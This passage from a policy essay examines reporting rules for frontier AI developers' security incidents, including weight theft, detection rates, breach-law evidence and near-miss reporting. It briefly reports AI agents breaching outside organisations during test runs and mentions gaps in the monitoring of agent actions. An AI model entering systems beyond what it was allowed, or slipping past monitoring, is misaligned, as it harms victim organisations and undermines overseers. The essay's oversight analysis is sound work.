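| Detection of copying | Whether the company met a fixed time limit in a surprise test | Hours taken and how the test worked |
| Critical flaws | Median repair time over the year | Flaws still open and the systems they affect |
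| Security level | Level, date and name of the assessor | Full assessment |
| Incidents | Yearly count by severity | Cause and timeline of each |
| Theft of weights | The fact and date, after containment or 30 days at most | What the company knows within 72 hours |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Share of actions recorded | Actions that the monitoring misses |
| Breaches by a model | Number of outside organisations entered | Names of the victims and the agent's transcripts |

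The public column alone would distinguish the two fictional developers that scored 100 on the Defense Department's scale. Alder, with 12 accounts that can read the weights, would be in the lowest range, and Birch, with 400, would be in the next. A thief would learn that Birch is probably the easier target, but not which accounts to attack.

Every company would have to fill in the same public fields, so none could leave out a bad result. An independent auditor with access to both the public fields and the annex would confirm that they agree. The regulator could read the annex's entries on unfixed flaws and monitoring gaps at the developer's premises rather than storing them, so a break-in at the regulator wouldn't expose them.

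The security level is the hardest field to place. Publishing it would show criminals which developer is weakest, and a 90-day delay wouldn't help much because moving up a level can take years. Still, it probably belongs in the public summary. The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic leaked in December 2026 anyway, without an assessor's name or any way to check them.

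## What reports reveal and whether they improve security

If a regulator's yearly summary lists nine security incidents at one developer and three at another, the developer with nine could easily be the safer one, though most readers would conclude the opposite. Lawmakers also need to know whether mandatory reporting leads companies to protect their systems better, which can't be determined from incident counts. An accurate report may change nothing, but managers have to inspect their own systems to write a report, and that may lead to improvements even if outsiders can't interpret what they submit.

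### Why the safer developer may report more incidents

An incident appears in the count only if the company detects it, decides that it meets the reporting threshold, and then reports it. On average:

reported incidents = true incidents × D × J × R

D is the chance that the company detects an incident, J is the chance that it judges a detected incident reportable, and R is the chance that it then files the report. The table applies this to two fictional developers, Cedar and Hazel.

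| | Cedar | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents in a year | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of detection (D) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of judging an incident reportable (J) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of reporting it (R) | 100% | 100% |
| Reported incidents | 9 | 3 |

Cedar has a third as many incidents as Hazel but reports three times as many. A reader who knew the three chances could calculate the true numbers, which are 9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5) = 20 for Cedar and 3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 for Hazel. A reader who assumed that both companies detect half of their incidents would estimate 36 at Cedar and 12 at Hazel, and would wrongly conclude that Cedar had more.

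The detection rates in this example are invented, but the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) warns that organisations with weak security may be unable to tell that a breach has occurred.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If Hazel buys better monitoring, its detection rate might rise to 60% while its true incidents fall to 40. It would then report 12 incidents, four times as many as before, even though it had become safer. A regulator that punished rising counts would be punishing Hazel for improving its monitoring.

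Companies that are used to reporting may also report more breaches. The Dutch data protection authority received 20,881 breach reports in 2018, and the Netherlands topped a European ranking of reported breaches. IAPP (2019), an association of privacy professionals, suggested two reasons unrelated to poor security. Dutch companies had already been under a similar reporting duty since 2016, and many international companies have their headquarters in the country.

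The most recent year in a series is usually incomplete as well, because companies report some attacks long after they happen. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes an analysis of thousands of notices to American state attorneys general, in which the delay between attack and report grew significantly after 2017. A recent fall in reported attacks may therefore only mean that some reports haven't arrived yet.

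### What a record without thefts can show

Thefts of model weights should be much rarer than ordinary incidents, so many reports will probably show zero thefts. Suppose that eight developers report no thefts for three years, a total of 24 developer-years. Assume for now that they would detect and report every theft.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. The exact calculation finds the yearly rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

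(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p ≈ 11.7%

Three years without a theft are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of about 12% per developer. At that rate, eight developers would together lose about one set of weights a year. The true rate could also be far lower. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 20 years for a group of 15 developers.

If developers detect only half of all thefts, the limit roughly doubles, to 23%. If they detect one in ten, the record can't rule out that every developer loses its weights once a year, because there would be an 8% chance (0.9^24) that all the thefts went undetected.

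Skilled intruders are hard to detect because they log in with real passwords, use the same administrative tools as the staff, and copy data slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic. Copying also leaves the original file in place. Ransomware groups announce themselves because they want payment, and banks eventually notice card theft because thieves have to sell or use the numbers. But a foreign intelligence service that copies model weights can run the model on its own computers, where outsiders won't see the results.

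Silence should therefore change a reader's mind less when the likely attacker is skilled. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a state group copied a developer's weights last year, and that the developer would detect and report such a theft only 20% of the time. After a year without a report, the chance falls only to about 17%:

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17

If you were worried about clumsy criminals whom the developer would detect 90% of the time, the same silence would lower the chance from 20% to about 2%. But even criminals can stay hidden for a long time. In 2014, thieves spent several months stealing 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot, which apparently learned of the theft only when a journalist reported it. In 2026, the AI developers were also late to discover breaches by their own models, which is another reason not to assume a high detection rate.

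### Incidents that companies know about but don't report

A company may detect an incident but decide it falls below the reporting threshold. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* quotes Australia's privacy regulator on a six-month period in which reported incidents fell by 16%. The regulator said this was partly because several organisations had decided that a ransomware attack wasn't a reportable breach, citing a "lack of evidence" that attackers had accessed or copied data.

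A company that keeps poor logs will often lack such evidence. If a threshold requires proof of copying, poor logs therefore lower both D and J, the chance of judging an incident reportable. Under the American state AI laws, J is close to zero for weight theft however good the logs are, because the theft must cause death or injury before it becomes reportable.

A company may also know that an incident is serious and keep quiet. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne looked for this in about 300 cyberattacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They separated attacks that companies had disclosed from those that companies had withheld and outsiders later uncovered, and used the fall in the share price as a rough measure of the damage.

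| | Attacks the company disclosed | Attacks it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in share value over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the monthly figures come to $72 million and $356 million. The researchers concluded that companies tend to hide the more severe attacks. Using a model of how managers weigh disclosure, they also estimated that companies disclose an attack only once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

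Investors may have been punishing the concealment, in which case the larger fall wouldn't show that the attacks were worse. The researchers partly addressed this with two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Both also indicated that the withheld attacks were more severe. The 40% estimate is less reliable because it depends on the model's assumptions. The study also can't include withheld attacks that nobody uncovered, which may be the largest group.

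The companies that kept quiet had fewer financial analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and less risk of lawsuits. An AI developer without listed shares has little or no stock analyst coverage, so R, the chance of reporting, could be fairly low unless a law or an insider raises it. Clear rules seem to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when the reporting threshold left them more discretion.

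Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing lists. Suppose the police know of 100 ransomware attacks, a data-recovery company knows of 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The police list therefore includes a quarter of the company's cases. If it also includes a quarter of all attacks, there were about 400. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method to Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2023, using police reports and two other sources.

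The calculation gives a wrong answer if the lists aren't independent, for example because the recovery company tells its clients to call the police. It also needs far more cases than AI developers are likely to have. An AI regulator could still compare developers' reports with complaints from victims and tips from employees. One serious breach that appears only in the complaints would justify inspecting the developer.

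### Notification laws and identity theft

The largest body of evidence on whether reporting duties work comes from a different kind of law, one that makes companies tell customers when someone may have obtained their personal data. California passed such a law in 2002, and by 2018 every American state had something similar. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet.

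In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. According to a longer working version of the paper, they counted complaints in each state every six months, which gave 800 observations, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and differences between states and periods that they couldn't measure directly.

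The working version put the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence range from 1.7% to 9.8%, so the effect was probably real but could have been quite small. The estimate also depended on the data available. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version, with figures only to 2007, found a fall of 2%. A post on Adam Shostack's blog noted that this early result wasn't statistically significant and criticised a news headline for treating it as proof of failure, since the data might have been too poor to show an effect.

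Identity theft can fall without security improving. Romanosky and colleagues point out that a notification law can reduce it in two ways. Consumers who get a letter can cancel a card or freeze their credit record, which makes the stolen data less useful. Companies can also invest in security to avoid sending such letters. The study measured only identity theft, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall.

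Neither effect was clearly strong. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring. In another survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored notification letters.

Later work suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers two decades of state laws. It uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends beforehand.

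| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Law also covers breaches of encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify consumers, or a right for them to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must notify even when it judges the risk to consumers to be low | About 5% more |

The first result is encouraging for AI laws, which mostly require incidents to be reported to regulators. Kesari argues that regulators matter because they can investigate breaches and recover damages for consumers, so a regulator that only files the reports might not have the same effect. The last result is more surprising. One possible explanation is that people who get many letters about minor breaches stop reading them, an early objection to breach notification laws.

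### Whether companies improved their security

Comparing breach counts before and after a disclosure law doesn't reliably show whether companies became more secure, because the law itself makes companies disclose breaches they would previously have hidden. Guo and Fluharty (2024), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior*, found that disclosure laws increased the number of incidents companies disclosed. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches.

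Studies that counted breaches disagree about whether notification laws reduce them. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect and found the same result across different kinds of company, breach and law. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, however, reports a significant fall in breaches. It also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

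It's hard to choose between them. The null result could mean that the laws prevented some breaches but exposed about as many that companies would have hidden. The study that found a fall is harder to dismiss this way, because extra disclosure should have pushed its numbers up. But companies that wanted to avoid sending letters could have looked less hard for intruders and so found fewer breaches. The changes in management are better evidence, since they don't depend on how many breaches a company found.

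Direct evidence of better protection would be more convincing. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) looked for it by measuring how promptly 213,810 companies updated their web server software. Servers usually identify their software and its version when somebody visits a site, and the Internet Archive keeps copies of this information. Old software is a reasonable indicator of risk, since the study also found that companies using it were more likely to be hacked.

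After California's law, companies based there ran server software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. In one estimate, the difference was about ten days, though it was about a month for the most popular websites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. Attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, so ten days could occasionally matter. But the effect was small for a law that lawyers at the time thought could be very expensive for companies that ignored it.

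Companies seem to respond more strongly to a specific reward. Murciano-Goroff summarises a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states where the law exempted lost data if it was encrypted. This could be true alongside Kesari's apparently conflicting finding that laws that cover encrypted data reduce identity theft. An exemption gives companies a reason to buy encryption, but it also lets them stay silent when a thief has taken the keys too. A law could limit the exemption to companies that can show the keys were safe.

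There is also some evidence on spending. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after the laws passed, and that their cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for bearing risk, fell. In *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, the increase was among companies that had a high risk of a breach or were in states with stricter laws. It also reports that companies that didn't invest became more likely to suffer a breach.

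Other companies prepared for the cost of a breach instead. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after the laws passed, and that breached companies reduced their investment. Holding cash helps a company survive a breach but doesn't prevent one. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) cites earlier research showing that companies made most of their security investments after an incident, or invested too little, even though prevention was cheaper and more effective.

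Spending more on security doesn't always reduce breaches either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) cites a study in which security investment was followed by fewer breaches at less digital organisations but more at highly digital ones. The suggested explanation is that sophisticated hackers treat the investment as a sign that a company has something worth stealing. This may apply less to frontier AI developers, which are highly digital but already widely known to hold valuable assets.

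### Whether customers punish a breach

The theory behind public disclosure is that customers will leave a company that loses their data, and that fear of losing them will make companies careful. Hydari and colleagues tested whether customers leave, using one large bank's data on debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks in 2014. They compared the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that didn't. Customers near a Lowe's could easily switch, so if customers do leave, sales at those stores should have fallen more after the breach became public.

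They found no such difference, but some customers may still have left. The margin of error allowed for a relative fall in sales of about 16%, although visits, which they could estimate more precisely, probably didn't fall by more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss customers who stopped going to Home Depot even where there was no Lowe's nearby. Still, the result fits the experience of the retailer TJ Maxx, which lost more than 47 million customer records and reported costs of $178 million. Romanosky and colleagues note that its quarterly profit was 47% higher a year later.

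Public disclosure has worked better in some other fields. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which restaurants raised their hygiene scores after they had to display them, and food-related illnesses fell. Diners can compare scores and choose the cleaner restaurant, but Home Depot customers had no such score for Lowe's, which might have had equally weak security without having reported a breach.

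### The public list of health-data breaches

Under a 2009 law, the US health department publishes a list of every reported breach of health records that affects at least 500 people. Each entry gives the organisation's name, the number of people affected and the type of breach. The list is one of the few long public records of security failures that name the companies, so it is fairly good evidence of what such a list can and can't do.

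The number of entries has risen steeply since 2010. Health care may have become less secure, but over the same period hospitals also moved from paper to electronic records, criminals took up ransomware, and organisations learned to detect and report more incidents. Researchers can't use the list to tell whether publication made hospitals more secure, because it covers the whole country and began together with the duty to report. They have no states without it for comparison and no equivalent counts from earlier years.

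The entries are more useful for showing how breaches happen. Lost and stolen devices and paper records made up a large share of reported breaches in the early years, but hacking now dominates. Organisations don't have to report the loss of properly encrypted data, so part of the fall in reported laptop losses may reflect wider encryption, which is a real improvement. A hospital can use the list to see which risks to work on next.

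A simple count also treats very different events alike. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which affected about 190 million people, is one entry, and so is a clinic's loss of 500 records. Thefts of model weights would vary similarly, since an old model about to be retired is worth far less to a thief than an unreleased one.

### How much carries over to AI developers

The effect on consumers' precautions probably applies least to stolen model weights, because a developer can't cancel a stolen copy the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. Others can still prepare a little. Software companies might fix flaws faster if they knew a criminal group had a model that was good at finding them, and other developers could check for the same intruder.

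Breaches by a model are much closer to ordinary data breaches in this respect. The victim can change its passwords, look for stolen data and warn its own customers, and these steps all work better with an early warning. The evidence on identity theft gives some support for telling these victims quickly, whether or not doing so makes the developer more careful.

Fear of losing customers probably motivates frontier developers even less than it did Home Depot. Stolen weights don't expose customers' bank details, so customers who like the model have little personal reason to switch. Governments and large companies may react more strongly, because they share sensitive files with developers and can write security terms into contracts.

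The studies of investment mostly covered routine measures, such as updating a server or encrypting a laptop. Larger and more disciplined companies already take these measures, which wouldn't stop a state agency with a $10 million budget. A reporting duty might push a developer to finish its ordinary security work, which would help against criminals. But nothing in these studies suggests that it would make a developer accept the isolated networks and slower research needed to defend against states.

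Researchers also won't be able to repeat the notification studies for AI. Those studies used data from 50 states and thousands of companies over many years. Suppose a new law halves the yearly risk of weight theft at each of eight developers, from 10% to 5%. They would suffer about eight thefts in the ten years before the law and about four in the ten years after. Even if they detected every theft, a difference that size could easily arise by chance without any change in risk. There is also no good comparison group, because the same few companies fall under nearly all the AI laws.

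In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues write that public data on the security of organisations under older regimes is too limited for firm conclusions about which approaches work best. Several of these regimes have run for decades, so requiring reports for a long time does not by itself produce this evidence.

### Data that would make reports informative

If assessors made enough surprise attempts to copy dummy data, a regulator could estimate each developer's detection rate. If Cedar caught 18 of 20 attempts in a year and Hazel caught 2, Cedar's true detection rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%, and Hazel's between 1% and 32%. The public could then see that Cedar had reported more incidents because it detected more of them. State attackers are better at hiding than most assessors, so the measured rate would probably overstate how often a developer would catch them.

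Counting near misses would help with the problem of small numbers. A near miss is an attack that got past some of a developer's defences before being stopped, such as one in which an intruder took over an engineer's account but couldn't open the weights. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every theft. In the earlier example, halving the risk would reduce the near misses at eight developers from 48 in three years to 24, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This comparison works only if the developers' detection rates stay the same, so the regulator would also need the test results.

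Companies won't volunteer near misses if each one can lead to a fine. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their mistakes and close calls to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. There is also a little evidence from breach laws. According to Murciano-Goroff, the Kansas City Fed research found that state laws with a cap on civil penalties reduced identity theft more than laws without one. He suggests that companies may notify people faster when the possible penalty is limited, but that a cap might also weaken the incentive to prevent breaches.

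Developers should also report how much activity produced the incidents. Anthropic had three breaches in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A company with three breaches in 10,000 runs would have a rate about 14 times as high, but both companies would report "three incidents". Test runs differ in length and danger, so it might be better to divide incidents by hours of agent activity with internet access. For theft of model weights by people, a regulator could divide by the number of accounts that can read the weights.

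The regulator would also have to define what counts as one incident. If an agent enters three organisations' systems during one test, a company could call that one incident or three. The definition should cover cases where evidence is missing. A rule could require a developer to report a suspected theft unless its logs show that nobody copied the weights. Poor record-keeping would then lead to more reports, whereas in the Australian ransomware cases it led to fewer.
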